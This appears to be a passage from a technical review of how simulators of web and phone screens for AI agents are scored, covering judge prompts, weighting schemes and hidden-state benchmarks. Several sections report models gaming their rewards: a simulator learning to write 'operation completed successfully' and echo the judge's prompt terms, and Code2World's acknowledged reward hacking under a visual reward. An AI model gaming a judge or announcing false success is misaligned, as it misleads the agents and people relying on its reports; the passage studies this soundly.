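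The prompt is also lenient about facts. It instructs GPT-4o to accept a recipe site's page if it contains the necessary recipe, "no matter hallucination", and says that GPT-4o need not check factuality for a Google search. This is reasonable for a news site, since no simulator can guess today's headlines, and Fang and colleagues argue that invented content can even make an agent's training data more varied. But a simulator can work out a bank balance after a transfer. If GPT-4o applied the same leniency there, a confirmation of £20 instead of £200 or a wrong banner might pass, because the page would have the right kind of content and all its buttons would work.

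### Descriptions of changes on phone screens

Describing only what an action changes can greatly improve a simulator's ratings. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this for phone apps in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* They trained one version of their simulator, MobileWorldModel, to describe the change and another to describe the whole next screen. On the MobileWorldBench benchmark, a Gemini model rated each description from 1 to 5 for each of accuracy, completeness and relevance, for a maximum of 15.

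| Model | Change description | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| MobileWorldModel-8B | 12.53 | 8.07 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 12.11 | 6.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.48 | 8.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.25 | 5.97 |

The two columns measure different tasks. Scores on the left are higher because a short description contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so they do not show that a model understands the action better when it describes only the change. The format also affects the ranking. Claude 4.6 Sonnet beat GPT-5.2 by 1.6 points on changes and lost by 1.4 on full screens, so a leaderboard based on full descriptions would be misleading about which model predicts changes better.

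Every model's change descriptions were rated lower for completeness than for accuracy or relevance. MobileWorldModel-8B scored 4.26 for accuracy, 4.62 for relevance and 3.65 for completeness. The ratings do not show whether the omissions were side effects, such as a transfer fee, or minor layout details.

The Gemini model rates each description as a whole. If a simulator describes a deletion but names the wrong order, or describes a transfer but gets the amount wrong, the rating depends on how heavily the model penalizes the mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a change description cannot express the difference when the next screen is completely new, as often happens after a payment.

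They also used whole-screen similarity to remove repetition from their training data. They merged transitions that had the same type of action if the screens before the action were more than 95% similar to each other, and so were the screens after it, according to DINOv2, an image-comparison model. This rule might well treat transfers of £200 and £20 as duplicates. It might also merge an accepted transfer with a refused one if the only visible difference is a small notice.

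### Weights for different parts of the screen

*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu et al., 2026) gives some parts of the screen more weight than others. In its simulator of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives a screenshot and an action and describes what will change. An image-editing model then redraws the screenshot to match. For training and testing, GPT-5 wrote reference descriptions based on the action and the real screenshots before and after it.

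GPT-5 also scored the predictions. It compared each one with its reference description on eight aspects and gave 1 for a faithful match, 0.5 for a partly correct one with notable omissions, and 0 for a contradiction or invention. The total is a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_a w_a s_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

where $s_a$ is the score for aspect $a$ and $w_a$ is its weight.

| Aspect | Weight | Share of the total |
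|---|---|---|
| Main editing area | 1.5 | 18.75% |
| User's action | 1.4 | 17.5% |
| Toolbar | 1.1 | 13.75% |
| Title bar | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| Application name | 0.8 | 10% |
| Side pane | 0.8 | 10% |
| Status bar | 0.8 | 10% |
| Navigation area | 0.6 | 7.5% |

Suppose a user deletes a table in Word and the simulator predicts that a different table will disappear. If everything else is right, the prediction scores 81.25%. If the only error were in the status bar, such as a wrong page number, it would score 90%. The error in the document therefore loses nearly twice as many points, which is an improvement on counting every element equally. But naming the application correctly earns 10% of the total score, and a prediction of no change could also score up to 81.25% if the deletion affected only the editing area.

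The weights, which apply to parts of the screen, would help less with a bank transfer. The balance, the confirmation and the advertising banner would probably all be in the main area of the page, which receives a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5 might give that area 0.5 whether the balance or the banner was wrong, so [weighting errors by severity] would need to separate the facts within each part.

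In training, Guan and colleagues combined this score with a penalty for length:

$$R = R_{\text{judge}} - \beta R_{\text{len}}$$

They set $\beta$ to 1. The penalty is zero if the prediction is between 75% and 125% as long as the reference description, and it grows in proportion to the excess or shortfall outside that range. It was meant to discourage padding, since long descriptions tend to include unsupported changes. For a reference of 40 tokens, the upper limit is 50, and a prediction of 60 tokens loses 0.2. That is slightly more than the 0.1875 it would lose for getting the entire editing area wrong. A simulator could therefore get a higher reward by leaving out a real side effect than by using ten extra tokens to mention it.

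The test set had 339 transitions. The untrained model scored 0.603. Training on the reference descriptions raised the score to 0.683, and reinforcement learning with the reward above raised it by only another 0.005, to 0.688. Guan and colleagues kept only successful task recordings and removed transitions in which the screen stayed the same, so the test set probably contains few commands that failed.

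They also measured how often an agent chose the same next action when it saw only the simulator's description as when it saw the real screenshot. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the agreement score rose from 0.499 for the untrained simulator to 0.564 for the fully trained one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 0.386 to 0.473. This measure could detect a false success, because an agent that believes a transfer went through will stop, while one that sees the refusal may try something else. It would probably miss a wrong transfer amount, since the agent would stop in either case.

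For the redrawn screenshots, a program extracted the text from the predicted and real images and matched each piece with the most similar piece in the other image. The full system scored 0.716, compared with 0.307 for an untrained image editor that received only the screenshot and the action. The score covers the whole screen, so it includes text that never changed. The program also discards short strings, which might include a cell containing "200", and it scores text by numerical similarity of meaning, so two different amounts can be rated as very similar.

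### How far WebWorld's objection holds

Xiao and colleagues reject both structural and text-overlap scores for websites. They argue that structural scores are uniformly low because HTML varies so much, and that text-overlap scores fail to separate good models from bad ones when the changes are complex. They give no figures for either claim.

The first claim is fair for exact comparisons of HTML. Two pages can look and work the same while using different tags and class names, so even an excellent prediction could match poorly. But the structural scores that Xiao and colleagues cite come from Fang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to rate accessibility trees, and those scores were not uniformly low. One step ahead, the content score was 35.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for the trained simulator. On a page like the order list, matching whole accessibility trees would instead give nearly every prediction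 a high score.

Some low scores may also come from differences in format that an evaluator could remove. Xiao and colleagues attribute the very low results of several older simulators on their benchmark to output format. Their conversion software already parses accessibility trees into a common structure. Parsing predictions the same way before comparing them would reduce the variation they object to while keeping element-level scoring.

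The claim about text overlap is stronger, at least for measures such as ROUGE. Suppose the real description is "The bank did not send £200 to R. Osei". The prediction "The bank did send £200 to R. Osei" is a false success, but all eight of its words appear in the real description, so its F1 for single words is 94%. "Payment refused" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the description. BERTScore would probably give this paraphrase some credit, but it can also give high scores to sentences that differ only in a "not" or a number.

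The coverage results from Chae and colleagues only weakly support the objection. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were 0.35 points apart, but they may have been equally bad at the task, and the trained simulator scored 9 points higher than both. GPT-4o judged coverage by meaning, so these results also provide little evidence about word overlap.

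## Realism scores given by a language-model judge

A judge-based score is a language model's rating of a predicted page. Unlike word-overlap or exact-match scoring, a language model can both detect a missing "not" and ignore a difference in a payment reference. Whether it does depends largely on which pages it receives and the questions in its prompt.

Xiao and colleagues publish the full prompts for their benchmark, WebWorld-Bench, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* does the same for AgentWorldBench. In *Code2World*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present a simulator that writes HTML for the next phone screen, along with their own prompts for scoring it.

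| Score | What the judge receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| WebWorld-Bench, Factuality | History, action, predicted page, real next page | Whether the prediction shows the action's main effect |
| WebWorld-Bench, Web Turing Score | History, action, and the predicted and real pages without labels | Which page is real |
| AgentWorldBench | History, action, predicted page, real next page | Five ratings from 1 to 5 |
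| Code2World, Action Adherence | Current screen, action, user's intent, predicted screen | Whether the prediction follows from the action |
| Code2World, visual scores | Predicted screen, real next screen | Whether elements and layout match |

### Marking the main effect

For the Factuality score, GPT-4o gives each prediction one of four marks:

- 1.0 if the main effect is present and unambiguous, ignoring small differences
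- 0.7 if it is mostly present but clearly incomplete
- 0.4 if the action affected the right kind of element but the effect is largely wrong
- 0.0 if the main effect is absent

Xiao and colleagues average these marks over nine groups of items, including long browsing histories, small changes such as opening a drop-down menu, and several page formats. WebWorld-32B, the largest version of their simulator, scores 71.0%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 (71.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (70.3%). Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, scores 40.1%. A simulator would average about 71% if nearly every prediction were "mostly" right, or if 71% were perfect and the rest worthless, so the average is not the share of predictions that were right.

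The prompt's wording is poorly suited to actions that fail. Under the prompt, the judge must identify the action's "intended main effect", check whether that effect happened on the predicted page, and then use the real page to better understand the correct outcome. Most clicks do what the user intends, but a click to pay does not if the payment is refused.

Suppose the bank refuses the £200 transfer to R. Osei because the customer has used up the daily limit, but the simulator predicts "£200 sent" and a balance of £1,040. A judge that works through the prompt's steps in order would find that the click was meant to send £200 and that the predicted page shows it as sent, so it could give this false success full marks. A judge that gives priority to the real page would see the refusal and mark the prediction 0.0. These marks are inferred from the prompt, not measured.

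| What really happens | Prediction | Mark if the judge looks for the intended effect | Mark if the judge follows the real page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses | "£200 sent" | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| The bank refuses | The refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| The bank sends £200 | "£20 sent", balance £1,220 | 0.7 or 1.0 | 0.4 or 0.7 |
| The bank sends £200 and charges £3 | "£200 sent", no fee | 1.0 | 0.7 or 1.0 |

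The second row is the most worrying, because a correct prediction could get no marks at all.

The score for the wrong amount is harder to predict. The prompt's introduction says to ignore minor differences that do not relate to the main effect, but a payment's amount clearly does. The definition of a 1.0, however, says to ignore small differences without that qualification, and "£20" differs from "£200" by one character. The judge could more easily miss the fee, because the prompt limits it to the "main and most direct" effect.

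Even an occasional lapse by the judge would favour optimistic simulators. Say the judge looks for the intended effect with probability $\lambda$ and follows the real page otherwise, and the simulator believes that the bank will refuse with probability $r$. The expected marks for its two possible predictions are

$$E[\text{predict success}] = (1-r) + r\lambda, \qquad E[\text{predict refusal}] = r(1-\lambda)$$

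so predicting a refusal pays only if

$$r > \frac{1}{2(1-\lambda)}$$

If the judge always follows the real page, the simulator maximizes its expected score by predicting a refusal whenever one is more likely than not. If the judge lapses a quarter of the time, the probability of a refusal has to exceed two-thirds. If it lapses half the time, predicting a refusal never raises the expected score, even when a refusal is certain. Xiao and colleagues did not train WebWorld on these scores, but anyone who used them to train a simulator or choose between versions would be selecting for false predictions of success.

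### Judging which page is real

For the Web Turing Score, GPT-4o compares the predicted and real pages without labels and picks one as the page from a real browser. The score is the share of items on which it picks the prediction. A perfect simulator would score about 50%, since the judge could only guess. WebWorld-8B scores 42.2% and Claude Opus 4.1 scores 47.4%.

A simulator's output can score high for realism and low for accuracy. In one group of items, the simulator describes how the page changes instead of writing the new page. Claude Opus 4.1 scores only 29.4% for Factuality on these items, yet GPT-4o chooses its descriptions over the reference ones 63.0% of the time. The reference descriptions are probably machine-written too, since Xiao and colleagues use a language model to produce such text, so the 63.0% probably doesn't reflect a comparison with human-written text.

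This test would probably favour the false success on the refused transfer. The history shows a completed form and a sufficient balance, and the prompt describes a believable outcome as a "logical and complete consequence of the action". Unless the history mentions the limit, a confirmation fits that description better than a refusal. The test might be stricter than Factuality about a wrong amount, because the judge can see that the user typed 200 and the predicted page shows £20.

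Xiao and colleagues repeated both evaluations with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. The table gives five of the seven simulators they compared.

| Simulator | Factuality, GPT-4o as judge | Factuality, Claude as judge | Turing, GPT-4o as judge | Turing, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 72.8% | 43.2% | 36.5% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.1% | 67.6% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 36.2% | 31.9% |
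| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 51.6% | 35.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1% | 37.0% | 23.0% | 16.2% |

They conclude that the rankings hold, which is true apart from one near-tie, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 moves 0.2 points ahead of WebWorld-8B on the Turing score. The gaps between models are less stable. WebWorld-8B is level with Gemini 3 Pro on Factuality when GPT-4o is the judge but 5 points behind when Claude is the judge.

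When the judge changes from GPT-4o to Claude, the scores for GPT-4o's predictions fall the most, by 7.9 points on Factuality and 14.4 on the Turing score. GPT-4o may score its own writing too high, or Claude may score it too low, and two judges are not enough to tell which.

Across all seven simulators, changing the judge moved the Factuality score by an average of 2.8 points and the Turing score by 7.9. Only the Factuality judge is told which page is real, so this difference is some evidence that a labelled reference makes judges more consistent.

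The Qwen Team tried a similar Turing test as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a simulator to make predictions that score well. Training barely converged. The team blames false negatives: when a prediction is almost identical to the real page, the judge has no sound basis for choosing between them, so it often rejects an excellent prediction.

If the judge picks the prediction with probability $q$, and the reward is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is $q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 1/2$. A perfect prediction has $q = 1/2$, so the reward is noisiest when the simulator is most accurate. A false success that fools the judge half the time would also earn the same average reward as a perfect prediction.

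The team also tried showing the judge the real page and two predictions, one from the simulator in training and one from its starting version, and asking which prediction was closer to the real page. This worked better but converged slowly. The reward was still only 1 or 0, and the judge's preference was unstable when both predictions were plausible and differed mainly in wording.

### Five ratings against the real page

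AgentWorldBench has 2,170 items from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phone apps and websites. Web pages make up 9.2% of it, or about 200 items. The judge, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real result and gives five ratings:

- Format: whether the output follows the conventions of the environment
- Factuality: whether the stated facts are correct
- Consistency: whether the output agrees with itself and with earlier steps
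- Realism: whether it behaves and reads like the real environment
- Quality: whether it is complete without being too long

The benchmark averages the five ratings and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, the larger of the team's two simulators, has the highest overall score at 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Newer models have since overtaken several of those in the comparison.

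The Qwen Team also distinguishes three classes of content. Deterministic content, such as the result of a calculation, must match exactly. Content that existed before the session, such as the version of an installed program, only has to be plausible, because the simulator has no access to it. Runtime metadata, such as times and process numbers, only has to be in the right format and within a sensible range.

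This solves the problem that a payment reference causes for exact matching. The reference and the time of the transfer are runtime metadata and can vary, but the new balance of £1,040 has to be exact because it follows from the old balance and the amount. The remaining daily limit is harder to score because it existed before the session, so a judge might accept any plausible value, including one that would have let the payment through. The prompt for software-engineering tasks rules this out by requiring success or failure to match the real result exactly.

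Instead of the three classes, the prompt for web pages lists details to check, including page titles, prices, form values and error messages. The judge must also penalize predictions that "invent successful navigation or content" when the real page is unchanged, loading or blocked. If the predicted main effect of the action is wrong, the judge may give at most 2 each for Factuality and Quality.

These instructions penalize a false success much more than WebWorld-Bench's prompt does, but a well-written false success could still score respectably. For the refused transfer, the most generous ratings that the rules seem to allow are 5 for Format, 2 for Factuality, 2 for Consistency, 3 for Realism and 2 for Quality, for a mean of 2.8. That is 56 out of 100 if the benchmark multiplies the mean by 20, or 45 if it counts a rating of 1 as zero. Both are upper limits, because a stricter judge could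 give the same prediction the minimum on most ratings for fabricating major content. The highest average that any model achieved on web pages was 54.66.

A wrong amount would probably lower the score less. If the judge took one point off each of Factuality, Consistency and Quality for "£20 sent", the mean would be 4.4. The rule for Quality could justify a larger deduction, since it sets a rating of 1 or 2 when the error would lead an agent to take the wrong next action. An agent shown "£20 sent" might well send another £180.

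The web prompt also includes an exception that tells the judge to rely on the interaction history if the real page appears "clearly inconsistent with the prior history". This could matter for refusals, because a payment that fails despite a sufficient balance might appear inconsistent to a judge that has no information about the daily limit.

### Agreement between judges and checks by program

To choose a judge, the Qwen Team tested how well candidate models could tell real results from simulated ones, and adjusted the prompts until the models' accuracy was stable. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate. Using the Turing test to choose a judge makes more sense than using it as a reward, because a judge that cannot spot a fake is unlikely to notice subtler errors.

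The team then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each score every model's predictions. GPT-5.2 was the strictest and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient, but all three ranked the models in nearly the same order. The rank correlations between pairs of judges were 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. With 16 models in the comparison, a correlation of 0.92 means that two judges' rankings of a model typically differed by just under two places. This agreement is good, but not enough to settle which model comes first when the top two are half a point apart.

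The correlations provide little evidence about how the judges treat refused payments. They are based on each model's overall performance, so three judges that all gave full marks to false successes could still agree almost perfectly on the ranking. They also measure agreement only among language models, and agreement with people who had carefully checked what each action did would be stronger evidence.

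An appendix to *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes programs that check specific facts in a prediction. One group of tests, called error handling, uses actions that actually failed, such as deleting a file that does not exist. The program checks that the prediction contains a suitable error rather than a plausible success. This is the published score closest to a direct measure of false success.

| Model | Judge's score on web pages | Error handling on web pages |
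|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.83 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.80 | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.42 | 60.0% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 50.98 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, its starting model | 48.55 | 68.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld-397B are less than half a point apart in the judge's score, but Claude misses 40% of the errors and Qwen only 15.5%. The error figures in the right-hand column are therefore much more useful than the judge's score for choosing a simulator to rehearse payments. Training as a simulator also improved error handling by 16.5 points but the judge's score by only 2.4.

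The tests have two weaknesses. Every item in the error-handling group is a failure, so a simulator that predicted an error every time would score 100%. Exposing such a simulator would require a matching set of successful actions, like the "valid twins" in GlobeBench. The team also kept only test cases on which the program's verdict agreed with the judge-based labels, which removes the cases that could show where the judge is wrong.

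Across all the program-checked tests, GPT-5.4 scores highest at 72.9%, and Qwen-AgentWorld-397B scores 67.1%. The team's table places Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 above the Qwen model, although the accompanying text ranks it second.

### Scoring without the real next screen

Zheng and colleagues give confirming payments and deleting critical data as examples of why phone agents need a simulator. But in their main score for correctness, Action Adherence, the judge sees only the current screen, the action and the predicted screen, not the real next screen. It rates from 0 to 10 whether the action took effect and the rest of the screen stayed as it should.

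The scoring guide treats a failed action as an error in the prediction. A flawless transition gets 9.5 or more, but if the action "clearly failed", as when the user clicks a button and the screen doesn't change, the prediction gets between 1.0 and 2.9. A simulator that correctly predicts that a dead "Transfer" button will do nothing would score below 3, while one that invents a neat confirmation page could score 10. If the simulator predicts a refusal notice from the bank, the score is harder to guess, but the judge has no evidence that the notice is right.

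A companion score, Action Identifiability, has a similar problem. The judge looks at the current and predicted screens and guesses which type of action came between them. It is instructed to answer "wait" if nothing significant has changed. If a simulator correctly predicted that the dead button does nothing, the judge would answer "wait", and the prediction would count as wrong because the real action was a click. The score also records only the type of action, so a click on "Transfer" and a click on "Statements" count as the same answer.

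The two visual scores do compare the simulated screen with the real next screen. Element Alignment measures whether the main elements are present and in the right places, and Layout Integrity measures whether the overall structure matches. These scores would be low if the simulator showed a full confirmation page when the real result was the old form with an error notice. They would hardly change if an amount were wrong, since "£20" and "£200" occupy almost the same space.

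Zheng and colleagues used the Android Control dataset to test Code2World-8B on new apps on familiar devices, and GUI Odyssey to test it on less familiar devices and on tasks that span several apps.

| Simulator and test set | Action Adherence | Identifiability | Element Alignment | Layout Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2World-8B, Android Control | 94.28 | 88.64 | 71.35 | 70.32 |
| Code2World-8B, GUI Odyssey | 92.73 | 78.22 | 55.46 | 49.78 |
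| GPT-5, Android Control | 94.02 | 90.15 | 74.13 | 69.78 |
| GPT-5, GUI Odyssey | 93.45 | 78.22 | 64.41 | 60.33 |

Code2World-8B's Action Adherence falls by only 1.6 points on the less familiar material, while Element Alignment falls by 15.9 and Layout Integrity by 20.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the small drop in Adherence to the simulator having learned how interfaces behave in general. That may partly explain it, but a simulator that made plausible but wrong predictions would produce the same pattern, because only the visual scores compare the prediction with what happened.

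The team trained Code2World-8B from Qwen3-VL-8B, which also supplied the training rewards and the final judge-based scores. Training on recorded screens raised the model's Adherence score from 59.20 to 78.45. Adding a reward for correct actions, judged with a prompt very similar to the Adherence prompt, raised it to 88.20, and combining this with a visual reward raised it to 94.28. Some of the later gains could come from learning to produce outputs that this particular judge scores highly. But agents that used the better-scoring versions also completed more tasks, so the gains are at least partly real.

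The team noticed this kind of effect when they used the visual reward alone. Element Alignment rose by 6.8 points, while Action Adherence rose by only 0.5 and Identifiability fell slightly. They describe this as a degree of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the intended task. They do not consider whether the action reward had a similar effect on Action Adherence.

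Xu and colleagues later reached 96.51 for Action Adherence with MobileWorldModel-8B, which leaves little room for this score to separate good simulators. They had also filtered their training data by giving Gemini 3 Flash the screens before and after each action, having it generate five guesses at what the user did, and keeping the transition only if the recorded action was among them. This removes mislabelled data, but like a filter for unchanged pages, it would probably also discard a silently refused transfer.

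### How simulators learn to announce success

Xiao and colleagues warn that WebWorld's over-optimism, which they call sycophancy, could hinder the training of reliable agents, and they recommend extra safety checks before anyone uses agents trained in WebWorld for high-stakes work. They do not report how often the over-optimism occurs. The average Factuality score cannot show this either, because the judge could score the same false success 0.0 or 1.0 depending on how it interprets the prompt.

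While a judge was scoring it on the five ratings, the Qwen Team's simulator learned to use phrases such as "operation completed successfully" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The rating method gives the judge the real result for comparison, but that was not enough to prevent this.

On a bank's page, such a phrase means that the money has moved, though in many other settings it would be harmless padding. If a simulator gets a higher reward for writing it, training can push the simulator to predict success even when its other evidence points to a refusal.

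The team made three changes:

- For some of the training data, a program now checks the prediction and returns a plain right or wrong. The team combines the judge's ratings and the program's verdicts in a ratio of nine to one. Praise does not affect a program that checks for a particular value or error code, but this only helps directly with actions for which someone has written a check.
- The judge's prompt now separates deterministic content from the rest, and praise in a part that must match exactly earns nothing. A confirmation message would get no credit under this rule if the judge treated the outcome of the payment as deterministic.
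- Software extracts the predicted page and passes only that to the judge. This keeps praise in the simulator's reasoning from influencing the score. It does nothing about a false confirmation on the page itself.

The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but does not say how often the self-praising phrases appeared before and after the changes. During the smaller simulator's 440 training steps, the Format and Quality ratings made most of their gains within about 90 steps, while Consistency and Realism took about 250. Factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 and remained the lowest of the five ratings throughout.

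Code2World's training could encourage false success even when the simulator's output contains no self-praise. Under the prompt for its action reward, the judge checks whether the "intended effect" occurred and gives a score below 3 out of 10 if the action clearly fails. As with Action Adherence, the judge does not receive the real next screen. This reward would therefore tend to train a simulator not to predict that a payment will fail, even when that prediction is correct.

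### The case for showing the judge the real page

The strongest reason to give the judge the real next page is that the judge often cannot work out the correct outcome without it. The bank's form may not show that the customer has used up the daily limit, for example. Without the real page, the judge has to predict the outcome itself, as the simulator did, and is likely to make the same optimistic guess.

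The Qwen Team argues that a reference turns an open-ended judgment of quality into a comparison of facts, and that this explains why its judges agreed closely. The team did not run the same ratings without the reference, so the detailed prompts may also have contributed to the agreement. WebWorld-Bench's Factuality score shifted less than the Turing score when the judge changed, which also suggests that a reference makes ratings more consistent, although the two scores differ in other ways too.

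The prompt also has to tell the judge to put the real outcome ahead of the intended one. WebWorld-Bench gives the judge the real page but then directs its attention to what the user wanted. It would be better to ask whether the prediction shows what actually happened, including any refusal. The judge also needs the page as it was before the action, which WebEvolver's judge did not have.

Zheng and colleagues could give the Action Adherence judge the real next screens as a reference with almost no extra work, since they already have them and use them for the visual scores. Getting such a reference is harder for irreversible actions in general, because someone must first have sent the money or deleted the file to record the next page.

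## Lasting effects that the page does not show

Even a judge that has the real next page can check only what that page displays, which may not include the lasting effect of a consequential action. Suppose a bank customer clicks "Delete" next to a loan agreement, confirms, and goes back to the start page. The document is gone from the bank's storage, but the start page looks the same as if the customer had clicked "Cancel". The difference appears only when the customer searches for the document, perhaps ten clicks later. A simulator could predict the confirmation notice perfectly and still list the loan agreement in those search results.

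Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give a simpler example from the command line. Deleting a file called report.txt may print nothing, but a later command to display the file has to return an error. In their account, one step of a real environment turns the stored state $s$ and an action $a$ into a new stored state $s'$ and an output $o'$, which is what the user sees:

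$$(s, a) \longrightarrow (s', o')$$

Each action has two results, a lasting effect on the site and the page that appears next. A score that compares predicted pages with real ones covers only the page. A simulator that writes only pages can keep track of the lasting effect only through the history of earlier pages and actions.

Long and colleagues' simulator, Trace2Env, keeps a separate record of the stored state. For each action, a language model proposes the next output and a list of changes to the record, and a program checks the changes before saving them. If the record has no entry for a file, the simulator treats the file's existence as unknown instead of assuming the file is missing. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) applies a stricter rule to simulated software tools, under which a transaction exists only if it was in the starting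 state or was created by a tool call with write permission. Without an explicit state, the simulator tends to invent accounts and transactions, and later turns build on them.

### Pairs of identical screens

*The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents StateAliasBench, which tests whether a simulator can take account of effects that are no longer visible. It consists of 800 "strict pairs" of sessions recorded in real Android apps. The two sessions in each pair reach the same screen by different routes, but the same next action then has different results.

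In the simplest deletion template, the user of session A chooses to delete a file and confirms, while the user of session B cancels. Both then open the same search page and search for the file. The search finds the file only in session B. The simplest copy and move templates also pair a user who confirms the operation with one who cancels it.

Write $O$ for the visible screen, $a$ for the next action, $Z$ for the hidden state and $Y$ for the result. Each pair satisfies

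$$O^A = O^B, \qquad a^A = a^B, \qquad Z^A \neq Z^B, \qquad Y^A \neq Y^B$$

The team checked the first two conditions on the complete input that each simulator receives, not just on the screenshots. They hashed both inputs in every pair, and the hashes matched in all 800 pairs for all three simulators. They also replayed one pair from each template three times, and all 150 runs gave the expected result.

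| Family | Templates | Hidden state | Action that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 9 | Whether a file exists in a folder | Searching for the file or opening the folder |
| Clipboard | 5 | The copied text | Pasting |
| Queues and playlists | 5 | The order of the songs | Opening the list |
| Timers | 6 | The time left, and whether the timer is running | Waiting, then checking notifications |

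Each family has 200 pairs. The file family is the most relevant to consequential actions, since losing a file usually matters more than losing copied text or the order of a playlist. But only five of its nine templates depend on whether a deletion happened. The other four depend on a copy or a move, which the user can normally reverse.

In the file family, the action the simulator has to predict is always searching or opening a folder. An evaluator who sorted the items by that action would label the whole family navigation, even though the right answer depends on an earlier copy, move or deletion.

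### Why the standard score is zero

The main score, PairCorrect, counts a pair only if the simulator predicts both results correctly:

$$\text{PairCorrect}_i = \mathbf{1}\left[\hat Y_i^A = Y_i^A\right]\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[\hat Y_i^B = Y_i^B\right]$$

In normal use, the three simulators receive the current screen and the action but no history. Their inputs for the two sessions are identical, so a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input must get at least one session wrong. All three score 0%, as would any other simulator used this way. The score confirms only that the current screen is not enough and, as Liu and colleagues point out, does not rank the simulators.

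A simulator that guesses is a useful baseline for the other results. Suppose that in each session it independently predicts session A's result with probability $q$ and session B's with probability $1-q$. It gets both sessions right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%. In the file family, where the file is either there or not, tossing a coin for each session would on average get half the sessions and a quarter of the pairs right.

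### Results for files

Liu and colleagues gave the simulators information about the past in several ways. The simplest was to add the full history of the session to the input. In the other versions, something else first worked out the current state, such as "the file is in the source folder but not in the destination", and the simulator received that:

- A general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B, read the full history and wrote down the state.
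- The same model worked from notes instead. Mobile-Agent-v2, a system that helps phone agents keep track of their tasks, had made the notes from the history.
- A smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, estimated the state after training on sessions with known states.
- The team supplied the true state, taken from the device just before the action.

The table gives PairCorrect for files only. Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B write HTML, and MobileWorld-TEXT-8B describes the next screen in words.

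| Information supplied | Code2World-8B | gWorld-8B | MobileWorld-TEXT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full history | 11.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% |
| State read from the history | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| State read from an agent's notes | 25.0% | 27.0% | 22.5% |
| State from the trained estimator | 79.0% | 84.0% | 61.5% |
| True state | 85.5% | 91.0% | 64.0% |

With the full history, all three simulators did worse than chance. The agent's notes raised them only to about chance. When Code2World used the state that Qwen3-VL-8B read from the history, it got 47% of individual sessions right but only 4% of pairs. A simulator that always gave both sessions in a pair the same answer would score 50% and 0%, so Code2World probably did something close to that.

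Training raised the share of file pairs in which Qwen3.5-2B recovered both states correctly from 1% to 86%. Its training set included 898 examples from the file family, none of which were test sessions. The skill partly carried over to Markor, a text editor that was not in the training data, where the model recovered 75.5% of the file states.

Liu and colleagues report results by family, not by template, so they give no separate score for deletions. If the 200 file pairs are spread evenly over the nine templates, about 111 of them depend on a deletion. That is enough for a useful combined score, with a margin of error of at most about 9 points. A single template would have only about 22 pairs and a margin of up to 21 points.

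### Clipboard, queues and timers

The other families gave very different results, as PairCorrect for Code2World-8B shows.

| Information supplied | Files | Clipboard | Queues | Timers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 11.5% | 51.0% | 0% | 0% | 15.6% |
| State read from the history | 4.0% | 42.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| State read from an agent's notes | 25.0% | 85.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 35.4% |
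| State from the trained estimator | 79.0% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 85.5% | 77.4% |
| True state | 85.5% | 100% | 61.5% | 99.0% | 86.5% |

The average alone may exaggerate how much the agent's notes help. It is 35.4% with the notes, more than double the 15.6% that Code2World gets with the full history, but 60% of the points behind the 35.4% come from the clipboard. That task is relatively easy because the answer is whatever the user last copied, which an agent has good reason to write down. Mistakes about the clipboard also do the least harm.

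Queues remain difficult even when the simulator is given the true state, because it has to reproduce a whole list in the right order. With files, it only has to show or omit one name.

### The right event and the wrong file

The models may have done poorly with history because they overlooked the deletion or the copy. Liu and colleagues tested another explanation, that the models picked up the change but applied it to the wrong file.

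The test used pairs of sessions with two files, a target and a distractor. In one session, the user completes the copy of the target and cancels the copy of the distractor. In the other, the user does the reverse. A summary such as "one copy succeeded and one was cancelled" fits both sessions, so a model must track which file was copied to tell them apart.

Qwen3-VL-8B recovered both states correctly in at most two of 100 pairs, whether it had the full history or one of three kinds of agent notes. In 50 to 59 pairs, depending on the method, it gave the target file the same state in both sessions.

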